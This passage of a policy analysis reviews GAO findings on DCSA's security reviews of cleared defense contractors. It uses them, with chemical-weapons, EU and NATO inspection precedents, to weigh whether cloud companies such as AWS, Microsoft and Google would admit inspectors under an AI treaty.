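GAO collected DCSA's documents and its data for fiscal years 2021 through 2025. It interviewed industry representatives and officials from DCSA, the military departments and the National Archives. In April and May 2025, it held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of the total. Each of the four regions had one group of industrial security representatives, one of computer and counterintelligence specialists, and one of managers. GAO picked the security representatives and specialists at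 random, with a mix of experience, and invited every manager.

GAO relied on DCSA's numbers and did not inspect contractors itself. It asked DCSA how the agency checks its data and judged the data reliable enough to use. But people who work with DCSA's main database told GAO that its records were often inaccurate or unavailable, partly because companies don't have to enter everything, so small year-to-year differences in DCSA's numbers probably don't mean much.

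### Reviews, facilities and staff

| Fiscal year | Completed reviews | Industrial security staff in the field | Reviews per field employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | 0.2 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | 9 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | 12 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | 16 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | 14 |

The number of reviews was low in 2021 and 2022 because DCSA monitored companies remotely during the pandemic instead of reviewing them. The number had recovered by 2024 but then leveled off, even though DCSA added 36 field staff. New representatives go through a three-phase training course, so some of them may not have been doing reviews yet.

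GAO says in its audit summary that DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required reviews. That figure is probably for 2023, the only year for which the audit gives the number of reviews due. Under the Pentagon's baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, 9,611 of the 12,519 facilities were due for one that year. DCSA completed 3,618, or 38%. If about as many were due in 2025, it completed 48% that year, so the summary may somewhat understate its current rate.

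At the 2025 pace, DCSA would need about 32 months to review every facility once. Meeting the baseline would require a review about every 16 months on average. Actual gaps vary widely because DCSA reviews risky sites first and postpones others. For a typical cleared company, accepting inspection has still meant a visit every two or three years. GAO notes that one representative can review a small site with no classified material in a day.

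Dividing 12,500 facilities among 329 field employees gives 38 each. But a national center looks after about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified information on site, which leaves the regional staff about 7,500, or 23 each. That figure understates the workload of the representatives who lead reviews, because the 329 also include managers and computer specialists, and a large site can occupy several employees at once.

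Besides conducting reviews, DCSA authorizes contractors' classified computer systems, of which there were about 4,550 in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Its representatives also advise companies between reviews. One told GAO that most of their visits to industry were not security reviews, and that they were "truly managing risk" on those other visits. A low review count therefore doesn't mean that DCSA ignores a site for years, although an advisory visit doesn't produce a rating.

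### More reviews from a distance

The annual totals include reviews that DCSA did remotely. Its national center completed 100 of these in fiscal 2025, about 2% of all reviews, and planned 800 to 1,200 for fiscal 2026. DCSA was lending the center eight people from the regions, mainly for this work. If those eight did all the planned reviews, each would complete 100 to 150 a year, around ten times as many as the average field employee.

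A classified data center wouldn't qualify for remote reviews. Remote reviews may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but they will make the annual count harder to interpret, because DCSA could report a large increase in reviews for 2026 without having visited many more buildings.

Field staff in all 12 focus groups criticized the center, and one participant said that every facility they took back from it was "a mess". The complaints were consistent across four regions and three kinds of employee, though field staff may be inclined to disparage a headquarters operation that took over part of their job. The center's leaders agreed that it was understaffed. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff, or about 86 facilities for each person.

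### What DCSA finds

GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. A violation is a failure to follow the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Nearly 60% of the 815 were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. An engineer would cause a data spill by pasting a secret figure into an ordinary email, for example.

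Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, as the rules require. Visiting officials would otherwise find it hard to discover a spill, since it may involve one message among millions. The count therefore depends partly on how honest companies are and how good they are at noticing mistakes. A company that reports five spills may be more careless than one that reports none, or it may have better monitoring.

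By September 2025, contractors and DCSA had closed 576 of the 815 cases, in 67 days on average. Two took more than 500 days.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that reviewers usually find themselves. At the end of September 2025, 1,032 vulnerabilities were still open:

| Subject | Open vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 20% |
| Deciding and recording who has access | 162 | 16% |
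| Reporting to the government | 137 | 13% |
| Computer system security | 111 | 11% |
| Everything else | 187 | 18% |

Most of the open problems concern people and paperwork. Only about one in nine comes under computer security, the category that would matter most in a data center. The share may be low because many cleared sites have no classified computers, or because technical faults are quicker to fix. Reviewers may also be better at spotting overdue training than badly configured servers.

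The 1,032 vulnerabilities are only those that companies hadn't yet fixed, so reviewers must have found more over the year. Of these, 310 had been open for 30 days or less. If that month was typical, reviewers find at least roughly 3,700 a year, or about 0.8 per review. The true figure is probably higher, because companies will have fixed some of that month's findings within days. But September is the end of the fiscal year, when field offices may rush to finish planned reviews, so that month's count may be unusually high.

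### The ratings for 2025

DCSA's own tally of ratings for fiscal 2025 is as follows:

| Rating | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 711 | 15.3% |
| Commendable | 1,637 | 35.2% |
| Satisfactory | 2,263 | 48.6% |
| Marginal | 20 | 0.4% |
| Unsatisfactory | 21 | 0.5% |
| Total | 4,652 | |

The total is 18 higher than the 4,634 reviews that GAO reported, a 0.4% difference that doesn't affect any conclusion here. DCSA supplied both figures, so the most likely explanation is timing. DCSA may have updated its records after giving GAO the data, or counted some reviews by the date of the rating instead of the date the review ended.

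In all, 4,611 sites, or 99.1%, were rated Satisfactory or better. Only 41 did worse, about one in 113.

One plausible explanation is that cleared companies mostly follow the rules. DCSA screens them before they enter the program, usually warns them before a review and publishes the spreadsheet it uses to score them. They could also lose their classified business if they do badly. Any inspection with those features should produce few failures.

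The 99% pass rate may also reflect lenient inspectors. DCSA expects its reviewers to help companies improve, and the reviewers have to work with the same security officers afterward. Agencies also need their contractors. Some of what field staff told GAO is hard to reconcile with so high a pass rate. In half of the focus groups, participants said that many companies' programs against insider threats were not working. One participant described asking a five-person company about its program and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it".

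Reviewers can find thousands of vulnerabilities a year and fail almost no sites, partly because a site can have several isolated weaknesses and still be rated Satisfactory. A Satisfactory rating is evidence that DCSA found nothing it considered serious enough to fail the site, though it may have found lesser problems.

Grading may also have become more generous. In February 2025, the compliance company ISI (2025) announced that it had earned a perfect score of 160 and said that less than 1% of cleared facilities achieve a Superior rating. In the 2025 tally, 15% of reviewed sites received that rating, which is nearly 6% of all cleared facilities. The new scoring method had been in use for only four months when ISI made its announcement, so its figure may describe the old method, under which a site's weakest category set its overall rating. If so, Superior ratings became many times more common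 in about a year, and security is unlikely to have improved that fast. However, ISI had an obvious interest in making its rating look rare.

Checking the inspectors would give better evidence. DCSA could send a second team to a random sample of sites without telling it the first team's rating. If the second team found many serious problems that the first had missed, the reviews would be too lenient or too shallow. DCSA could also compare no-notice reviews with announced ones, but it would have to choose some sites for no-notice reviews at random, because it now reserves them for sites that already look suspicious. Finally, it could check how it had rated sites where secrets were later lost.

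None of these comparisons appears to be public. Industry representatives have given DCSA a list of inconsistencies between its regions, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. DCSA replied that it wanted a consistent process but that outcomes could differ because they depend on risk. That is reasonable, but such differences make leniency hard for outsiders to detect. DCSA also told GAO that it publishes no annual report on trends in its reviewers' findings, though it briefs industry on common failures.

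### What happens when reviews are late

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. If that is read as a simple multiple, a site that would have had two vulnerabilities at an on-time review would have three to five a year later. Participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups also said that long gaps between reviews increase risk.

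It is believable that delaying reviews leads to more problems, since staff leave, software ages and people forget their training. The size of the effect is less certain, because GAO doesn't explain how DCSA calculated the range or whether it compared similar sites. DCSA tends to postpone reviews of low-risk sites, which should have fewer problems to begin with, so the real effect could be larger. But DCSA was also seeking money for more inspectors, so it had reason to stress the harm from delay.

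The 99% pass rate covers only the sites that DCSA reviewed in 2025. DCSA did not review nearly 8,000 others that year, some of which were already overdue for review.

In June 2023, DCSA's director asked the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who oversees the agency, for more staff. DCSA said it had the resources for only about 25 to 30% of the oversight required. It proposed three levels of investment, labeled 100, 70 and 30%. The fullest would have added 436 people over the Pentagon's multiyear budget plan, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer specialists. That would have more than doubled DCSA's industrial security staff in the field, who numbered 294 at the time.

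By September 2025, the Under Secretary's office had adopted none of the options. Its officials told GAO that the proposal had not shown enough connection to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act on it. They may have been right about the data, since DCSA's case rested partly on projections of problems that nobody had yet found and that only more reviews could find.

DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, up from about $103 million two years earlier. Some of the increase went toward developing a new database. The agency has been spending $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, but its officials said they had little freedom to move that money to industrial security.

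The Pentagon has looked at requiring fewer reviews, or giving more of the work to the military departments, instead of funding the extra posts. In its August 2026 response to GAO, it said it had already reassigned some DCSA staff to industrial security and merged two offices under one layer of management.

The planned change to the review schedule could make the figures look much better without any additional visits. If the Pentagon doubled the intervals to 24 and 36 months, about 4,800 reviews would fall due each year, and DCSA's 4,634 would cover 96% of them. The average site would still wait as long between reviews as it does now. The change could be sensible if the Pentagon openly accepts the added risk, which is one of the options GAO suggested.

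Companies are also taking over some of the checking. Since January 2026 they have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. DCSA has also tested Operation Torch, a program that would give contractor personnel more of the tasks in a security review.

### What the public can learn about AWS, Microsoft and Google

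DCSA does not normally publish results for individual sites, and there appears to be no public rating for any AWS, Microsoft or Google facility. Nobody outside the government and the companies can say how often DCSA has visited their classified data centers, what it found or how quickly the companies fixed any problems.

Keeping the results secret makes sense because a list of weaknesses at named sites would help spies. But even military departments told GAO that they had limited access to DCSA's data on the companies that hold the departments' classified contracts.

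DCSA used to recognize some contractors with Cogswell awards for outstanding industrial security. It ended the awards in April 2026 to concentrate on "mission-critical priorities", according to *An Important Update on our commitment to the Defense Industrial Base* (DCSA, 2026). The awards identified only good sites, so they were never a substitute for publishing ratings. An award for one Amazon office, for example, would not have shown how secure a data center in another state was.

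A company can announce its own rating, as ISI did, but it has little reason to publicize a middling one, so the ratings that become public will tend to be excellent. The hyperscalers disclose little about their classified sites in general, and their government customers can learn about a bad rating from DCSA, so the hyperscalers' silence isn't a sign of poor ratings.

Product launches provide some indirect evidence of how cloud companies fare in these reviews. When AWS opened its Secret cloud to defense contractors in June 2026, Amazon offered up to $20 million to help companies start using it, which it would have been unlikely to do if its clearance were in serious doubt. A company with an invalidated clearance can't take on new classified contracts, so AWS has presumably avoided invalidation, as have Microsoft and Google if they are still winning such work. It is impossible to tell whether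 their sites are rated Superior or barely Satisfactory.

Across the program, about 99 in 100 reviewed facilities are rated Satisfactory or better, but the hyperscalers' sites are too unusual for that figure to show how they perform. Participants in seven focus groups said that much depends on how capable and committed a company's security staff are. One recalled an owner who doubled as security officer and said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer". Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford full-time specialists, which should help them. But their systems are much larger and more complicated than those of most cleared companies, and the intelligence agencies that inspect some of the most sensitive ones don't publish even the totals that DCSA does.

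Journalists revealed the best-documented failure of oversight at any of the three companies, Microsoft's use of digital escorts, which involved unclassified systems. The classified regions could have similar problems that inspectors either missed or found and fixed quietly, or they could have none.

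## Does accepting security reviews show willingness to admit outside inspectors?

The inference from DCSA's reviews to international inspections has four premises:

1. The government's oversight of cleared cloud companies is intrusive.
2. The companies accept it freely.
3. A company that accepts one inspector would accept another with similar powers.
4. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have similar powers.

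If all four premises are true, AWS, Microsoft and Google would admit treaty inspectors. Each has some merit, but the premise that a company would treat different inspectors alike is the hardest to defend.

### Is the oversight intrusive?

DCSA has far more access to a cleared company than ordinary customers have to a cloud company. It can arrive unannounced, inspect any area the company controls and question employees without their managers present. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the company to cooperate with private contractors who represent agencies, and to make available employment and security records kept at other locations.

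But most of this scrutiny concerns how the company guards government secrets. A reviewer can track a failed disk until it is shredded without learning how the company trains its AI models or what it charges for them. The company can also limit its clearance to a subsidiary, and reviewers typically visit a cleared site only every two or three years.

Oversight of a classified region is intrusive about people and buildings, but much less so about the commercial secrets that an AI inspection might expose. A defender of the argument could reply that inspectors still see much of the technology behind the commercial cloud, but a company never has to bring an unreleased AI model or a list of its commercial customers into the region.

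### Do the companies accept it freely?

No law makes a cloud company seek classified work, and a company that comes to regret its security agreement can end it.

The government also pays very well, offering up to $21.6 billion in the Pentagon's next cloud contract. The companies still consent freely, just as most people choose their jobs even though they work for money. But their consent shows only that they consider the contracts worth the inspections, not whether they would accept inspections without payment. An AI treaty probably wouldn't pay companies to admit inspectors, although governments could offer something else, such as permission to buy advanced chips.

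The best evidence that a hyperscaler can refuse the security requirements of military work comes from Google. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that in early 2018 a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. The feature Bloomberg describes would have put a customer's data on dedicated hardware, which is a looser separation than the air gap around a classified region.

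Accounts of the outcome differ. One person told Bloomberg that Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the engineers managed to reduce its scope. Google could easily have found other people to build the feature, since it wasn't technically very difficult.

The refusal encouraged a larger protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 4,000 people, roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff, signed a petition, and some resigned. Google decided to let the contract expire, although it had reportedly expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons work but not other sales to the military.

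So a hyperscaler could turn down military work and stay in business. But the case is little evidence of how cloud companies view outside inspectors, because the engineers objected to helping the government wage war, and Bloomberg reports no complaint from them about security reviews.

By November 2021, Google was again seeking Pentagon work. Fortune (2021) reported that it wanted a share of the Pentagon's joint cloud contract. It won one the following year. The director of the Pentagon's innovation unit suggested that Google's leaders had been caught "flat-footed" in 2018 and were now better prepared for a fight with their staff.

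In February 2025, Google removed its pledge about weapons from its public website. In 2026, it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked, but this time the company went ahead.

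By then, refusing had become riskier. When the AI company Anthropic rejected the same kind of terms, the Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and all defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic was fighting the label in court when Nolan wrote in May. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not inspections, but other suppliers will have noticed the result. Accepting government oversight in 2026 therefore reveals less about a hyperscaler's preferences than it would have in 2018, when Google dropped Maven apparently without any comparable penalty.

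The Google case also suggests that people within a company may disagree about such things. In 2018, a handful of engineers delayed a product that their managers wanted. In 2026, a researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that colleagues worried about the military using their systems in ways they could not see or verify. Employees with that worry might well press their company to admit outside inspectors, whatever its managers preferred.

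### Would they accept a different inspector?

If the inspector were different but the inspection were otherwise the same, the company would already have the escorts, door logs and staff used to answering questions. Besides DCSA, AWS also admits external auditors, who check it against more than 2,600 requirements over the year. Depending on the program, they may interview employees, watch security camera feeds and examine equipment such as electronic door controls.

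But DCSA has advantages that a treaty inspector would lack. It works for one of the largest customers of the companies it reviews, it wants the same secrets kept, and it mostly visits buildings that the companies have set apart for government work.

Being a customer is not enough to get into these companies' data centers. AWS does not let customers tour its data centers and keeps the locations confidential. It offers them auditors' reports and a digital tour instead. Google gives no public tours, for security reasons. Microsoft is more open and admits visitors, including tour groups, if they have a valid business reason, such as compliance or auditing, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and get approval from the data center's management. Visitors wear badges marked "Escort Only" and must stay with their escort.

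AWS explains that its data centers serve many customers, and a tour would bring an outsider physically close to all of their equipment. This problem mostly doesn't arise in a classified region, where the only customers are the government and its contractors. It would apply fully in a commercial data center, where AI inspectors would often want to go.

Auditors inspect shared data centers too, which shows that the problem of sharing is manageable. But the company hires the auditors and controls who comes in. AWS requires one of its approved employees to apply for access on a third party's behalf, and Microsoft's managers review each visitor in advance. A treaty inspector would come whether or not the company had asked for a visit.

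A treaty inspector may be as discreet as a DCSA reviewer, but has to tell an international body whether the company's declarations are true, even if the company objects to the finding.

European financial regulation is a closer comparison than DCSA's security reviews. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU regulators name technology companies as critical to the finance industry and supervise them directly. In November 2025, they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The oversight includes annual risk analyses and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

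These European regulators answer to neither Amazon nor the US government, so they count as outside inspectors of an American company. They are also interested in its ordinary commercial systems. But the companies face this oversight because European law imposes it on firms that serve banks there, and giving up those customers would be expensive. The regulators want to know whether banks' computers will keep working, which is much less sensitive than how a company trains its best AI model. Designation for this oversight shows that hyperscalers will do business under foreign supervision, but their conduct during inspections would be better evidence of their willingness to admit inspectors.

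### Would treaty inspectors have similar powers?

Nobody knows what powers inspectors would have under an AI treaty, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is the model that written proposals mention most. Its inspectors have visited private industry many times, with 383 industry inspections in India alone by June 2024, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and substances close to them, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. Inspectors can also visit big plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. DESNZ tells British companies that inspectors essentially check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities fit the treaty.

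In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts the inspectors at most private plants. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* set out how a routine visit works:

1. The OPCW notifies the State Department, which sends the company written notice within six hours or as soon as possible after that.
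2. BIS asks whether the company consents. If it hasn't agreed within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant.
3. BIS can send an advance team to help the plant prepare, free of charge.
4. The inspectors arrive with American escorts. The company briefs them on the site for no more than three hours.
5. They look around the plant, check records and interview employees with US representatives present. They can also ask for photographs and samples.
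6. Within 24 hours of finishing, they go through their preliminary findings with the company and its American hosts. The final report is confidential, and BIS gives the company at least seven working days to comment on it.

The main rules compare with DCSA's as follows.

| | DCSA security review | Routine chemical inspection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company's security agreement and the NISPOM | The Convention and a 1998 US law |
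| Inspectors' nationality | American officials | OPCW staff from many countries, with American escorts |
| Notice | Usually given, but DCSA may arrive unannounced | At least 24 hours for Schedule 1, 48 for Schedule 2 and 120 for other plants |
| Duration | No limit in section 117.7; ordinarily up to 30 days between the first and last briefings | 96 hours for Schedule 2 and 24 for Schedule 3 and other plants, unless both governing sides agree to more; a site agreement sets the time for Schedule 1 |
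| Scope | The security program, with access to all areas and receptacles that the contractor controls | The declared plant and related records, with other areas open only to clear up a doubt |
| Right to object to an inspector | None in section 117.7 | The US government has one, but the company doesn't |
| Protection of trade secrets | No specific rule in section 117.7 | Managed access, confidential reports and a right to sue the US government |
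| Penalty for refusal | Loss of the clearance and the classified work | Up to $48,119 a day, and possibly a year in prison |

DCSA has stronger formal powers than the OPCW. It can stay longer, come without warning and interview people in private. The OPCW visits less often. It chooses among ordinary organic chemical plants partly at random, and no such plant can receive more than two routine visits a year.

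The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants. The combined limit is 3 plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower, so a country with 100 such sites could receive up to 8 inspections and one with 1,000 up to 20. A large cloud company used to DCSA reviews would have little reason to object to the length or short notice of a visit on these terms.

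A cloud company could object to where the inspectors go. The OPCW visits the plant where a chemical company earns its revenue, while DCSA visits the part of a cloud company that holds government secrets. A hyperscaler might worry more about inspectors with weak powers in a commercial AI data center than about inspectors with strong powers in a classified region.

Congress evidently thought foreign inspectors called for extra safeguards. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an FBI agent accompanies the inspection team to private plants. When deciding whether to reject an inspector, the President must give great weight to any reasonable belief that the person would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being". Courts can't review the objection. But once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the government can't remove anyone from the team for that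 inspection.

The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from pricing, personnel, research and patent data unless the Convention requires access. Samples from American plants can't go to a foreign laboratory. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency may not join the escorts, presumably to reassure chemical companies that a treaty visit won't become a search for violations of domestic rules.

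Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States for compensation. The company must first produce evidence that the inspectors caused the leak, and the government must then disprove the claim. If the government loses, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped leak the information.

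The lawmakers who wrote these rules didn't treat all inspectors alike, which weakens the idea that companies would. The rules also show that a law can address many of a company's objections, which is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty. But some of the safeguards would be hard to copy. Chemical inspectors can do much of their job without research data, while an AI inspector may need the code and records of a training run, which are research data.

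Security reviews also have a different legal basis from treaty inspections. To get a clearance, a company gives up some of its freedom to keep officials out. For treaty inspections, the chemical weapons law bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right as a condition of a contract, so a company can keep its government contracts and still make inspectors get a warrant. If Congress put the same rule into an AI law, the Pentagon could not use its cloud contracts to get the hyperscalers' advance consent to treaty inspections.

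Willfully blocking a legally authorized inspection is an offense. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* counts each day as a separate violation, so a full year of refusal could cost about $17.6 million. A hyperscaler could easily afford that, so the threat of prison and a court order to comply would probably matter more. The U.S. Code also lets the President deny any inspection that may threaten national security.

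### Changing one feature at a time

Harbor Cloud, the invented company from the earlier example, can help separate the effects of payment, purpose and nationality. It starts with a paid contract, and DCSA officials check how well it protects Secret data.

In the first case, the government stops paying but still wants Harbor Cloud to hold the data and accept the reviews. The inspectors, the building and the questions stay the same. Harbor Cloud would probably end the agreement, return the data and find another use for the building. To keep the arrangement, the government would have to rely on a law or on the company's patriotism.

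Next, still offering no payment, the same officials ask to see Harbor Cloud's commercial data center to check how much computing power it is using to train AI. They might learn things there that a competitor would pay for. A bad AI inspection could also hurt Harbor Cloud much more than a bad DCSA review, because the company might have to stop training its most valuable model instead of just fixing its badge system.

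Finally, suppose an international team replaces the American officials. Harbor Cloud now has to worry that an inspector might pass its designs to a foreign rival. But if the same body inspects its competitors in China, Harbor Cloud gets some assurance that they are following the limits too, which a purely American inspection can't offer. For this reason, a company that would refuse American inspectors acting alone might accept international ones.

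Harbor Cloud would probably have stopped volunteering well before the foreign inspectors arrived. The loss of payment and the move into the commercial building could matter as much as the inspectors' nationality, or more, though people who discuss treaty inspections tend to concentrate on nationality. The drug companies' opposition to biological weapons inspections doesn't show how much nationality matters, because the proposed inspectors would have differed from the Food and Drug Administration's in purpose as well.

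If a foreign team offered to do the same check of how Harbor Cloud protects American secrets, the US government would normally have to decide whether to let them in, and the company's own willingness might never come up.

### An example with numbers

Suppose someone who knows nothing about DCSA thinks there is a 30% chance that a given hyperscaler would willingly admit outside inspectors. Suppose also that 95% of willing companies would accept DCSA's reviews. So would 90% of companies hostile to outside inspectors, because they want the contracts too. The percentages are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 such companies:

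| | Willing to admit outside inspectors | Hostile to them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Companies that accept DCSA | 285 | 630 | 915 |

Of the 915 companies that accept DCSA's reviews, 285 (about 31%) are willing to admit outside inspectors. Learning that a company accepts the reviews raises the estimated chance that it is willing to admit outside inspectors by only one percentage point.

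AWS, Microsoft and Google have all accepted government oversight, but that adds little evidence. Even if their acceptance counted as three independent signs of a single industry-wide attitude, the estimate would rise only to about 34%.

Accepting DCSA security reviews is weak evidence of willingness to admit outside inspectors, because companies hostile to inspectors accept the reviews almost as often as willing ones do. A 90% acceptance rate among hostile companies seems realistic. If the rate were only 30%, the estimated chance that a company accepting the reviews is willing would rise to 58%. Accepting the reviews brings a hostile company money, and DCSA sends no foreigners and mostly stays out of the company's commercial buildings. Google avoided some military work for a time for reasons unrelated to inspectors, so its absence would not have shown hostility to them either.

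An action that hostile companies would rarely take, such as inviting unpaid foreign inspectors into a commercial AI data center, would be better evidence. If 40% of willing companies and only 2% of hostile ones would do that, a single invitation would raise the estimated probability that a company is willing from 30% to about 90%. A company's lobbying on an inspection bill would also be useful evidence, because a hostile company has a strong reason to oppose it.

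### Willing or able?

DCSA's reviews are better evidence that a company could host inspectors safely than that it would be willing to. A company that can't control who enters its buildings, keep records or make staff available for interviews should have trouble passing one.

Suppose the estimated chance that a company is able to host inspectors also starts at 30%. If 95% of able companies and 20% of unable ones would pass a review, a pass raises the estimate to 67%. DCSA may be more lenient than that, given how few sites it fails. But even if half of the unable companies would pass, the estimate would rise to 45%, a much bigger change than for willingness.

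The hyperscalers' commercial data centers also have many of the controls that a visit by foreigners would require. Microsoft screens everyone for metal when they enter and leave the server floor and allows only approved devices there. Cameras record the front and back of every rack. An inspector could walk through under escort with little chance of copying anything, and the company would have a recording if a dispute arose.

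The companies might have more trouble producing older records. Microsoft keeps its camera footage for at least 90 days unless local law sets a different period. Chemical plants must show inspectors records going back to the start of the previous calendar year, according to BIS. If an inspector working under an AI treaty asked in December about equipment moved in February, the footage might be gone, even if the company was willing to hand it over. The treaty could solve this problem fairly easily by specifying in advance which records companies must keep and for how long.

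## Foreign officials and treaty inspectors at classified sites

The United States already lets some foreign officials check how American companies protect secrets. In 1988 it even let Soviet officers keep watch outside a private missile plant in Utah. These cases test the argument more directly than DCSA's reviews do, because the inspectors came from another government.

### What a foreign visitor may see under US rules

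The NISPOM does not ban foreigners from a cleared company's buildings, but it restricts what they can learn there. The Department of Defense defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". By that definition, a foreign official who could have read a technician's monitor has had access even if they didn't look at it, while one who only walks past a locked rack with no screen attached arguably has not.

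Only US citizens can get a personnel clearance. In rare cases, the government gives a limited access authorization to a foreign employee who has a special skill that it urgently needs and can't readily get from a cleared citizen. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the United States could release to the employee's country. It might suit a Canadian engineer on one project, but not a treaty inspector, who would be checking the company rather than working for it.

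Foreign officials who want to see classified information at an American company normally apply through their embassy. The US agency responsible for the information decides whether to allow the visit and tells the company what it may disclose. Even if the agency approves an ordinary visit, the company can turn the visitors away, which it can't do to DCSA without risking its clearance.

The United States also has security agreements with many allies that let each side's security officials visit the other to see how it protects shared secrets. An American contractor may therefore have met foreign officials who were checking on security, but those officials came to protect their own country's information.

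### NATO's approval of AWS

In September 2026, AWS became the first cloud provider approved to handle NATO Restricted information in all of the alliance's member states. NATO relied on Spain for the assessment, according to *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026). AWS documented its compliance with NATO's security rules for public clouds. The National Cryptologic Center, part of Spain's intelligence service, then assessed AWS's services against those rules, and NATO approved the findings and shared them with its members.

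The Spanish authorities also approved AWS's region in Aragón for Spain's equivalent of NATO Restricted information. The approval required a security evaluation of the data centers. It is unclear whether Spanish officials toured the buildings or worked mainly from documents, a difference that mattered a great deal in the digital escort case.

*AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* (Kelly, 2026) reports that NATO's approval covers 15 AWS regions, only seven of which are in mainland Europe. Most of the others are presumably in North America. Spain probably didn't send people to all 15, so most of the approved buildings may never have had a Spanish visitor.

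The data is also only NATO Restricted, the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, although Kelly's article describes it as highly sensitive. Under US rules, a contractor's employee doesn't need a personnel clearance to see NATO Restricted information.

Each country still decides whether its own systems may run on AWS. The NATO approval gives the 32 members a shared starting point but doesn't automatically authorize AWS, as Le Monde Informatique's *AWS obtient le feu vert de l'Otan pour traiter des données classifiées* explains. Some members have done their own checks. Portugal's National Security Office and a private auditor, Adyta, both evaluated AWS before certifying its European regions for restricted national information. The renewed certificate covered 66 AWS services.

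These approvals are better evidence about AI inspections than the low level might suggest, because they concern AWS's public cloud, which commercial customers also use. AWS let foreign security agencies scrutinize that cloud. But the agencies represented potential customers and wanted to know whether AWS could keep their information safe, not what its other customers were doing. Even so, the approval took a "sustained, multi-year effort", according to an AWS executive quoted by Kelly.

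### Classified clouds for Australia and Britain

Allies also buy clouds for much more sensitive information. In July 2024, Australia announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies. The Prime Minister's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence* describes a purpose-built system that AWS will set up with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. AWS will build and run it, according to iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud*.

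Google has taken on similar work with its air-gapped product. In September 2025 it won a £400 million contract from Britain's Ministry of Defence. *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025) reports that Google will hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the system. Google Cloud (2025) said the data would stay in Britain under the ministry's direct control. That December, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Google's Australian subsidiary for an air-gapped cloud.

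The inspection rights in these contracts don't appear to be public. Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, certifies buildings that store Top Secret information, so its officers will presumably examine AWS's sites closely. If the British ministry houses Google's system in a military building, officials won't need Google's permission to enter.

An ASIO officer reports to neither Amazon nor the US government and so counts as an outside inspector of an American company. The Australian cloud differs from DCSA's reviews mainly in the inspector's nationality, since Australia also pays AWS and wants its own secrets protected in facilities set aside for them. AWS took the contract, so a hyperscaler evidently won't refuse inspectors just because they are foreign, at least when they come from a close ally.

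In 2022, after about 18 months of negotiations, Microsoft withdrew from plans to build high-security data centers for Australia's Office of National Intelligence, according to Capital Brief. Companies abandon large contracts for many reasons, including price, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of Microsoft's attitude to Australian inspectors. But it does show that a hyperscaler can withdraw, an option the company in the Soviet case may not have had.

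### Soviet inspectors at a private missile plant

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To check that production had stopped, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's plants. The Soviet Union chose Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. It was the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

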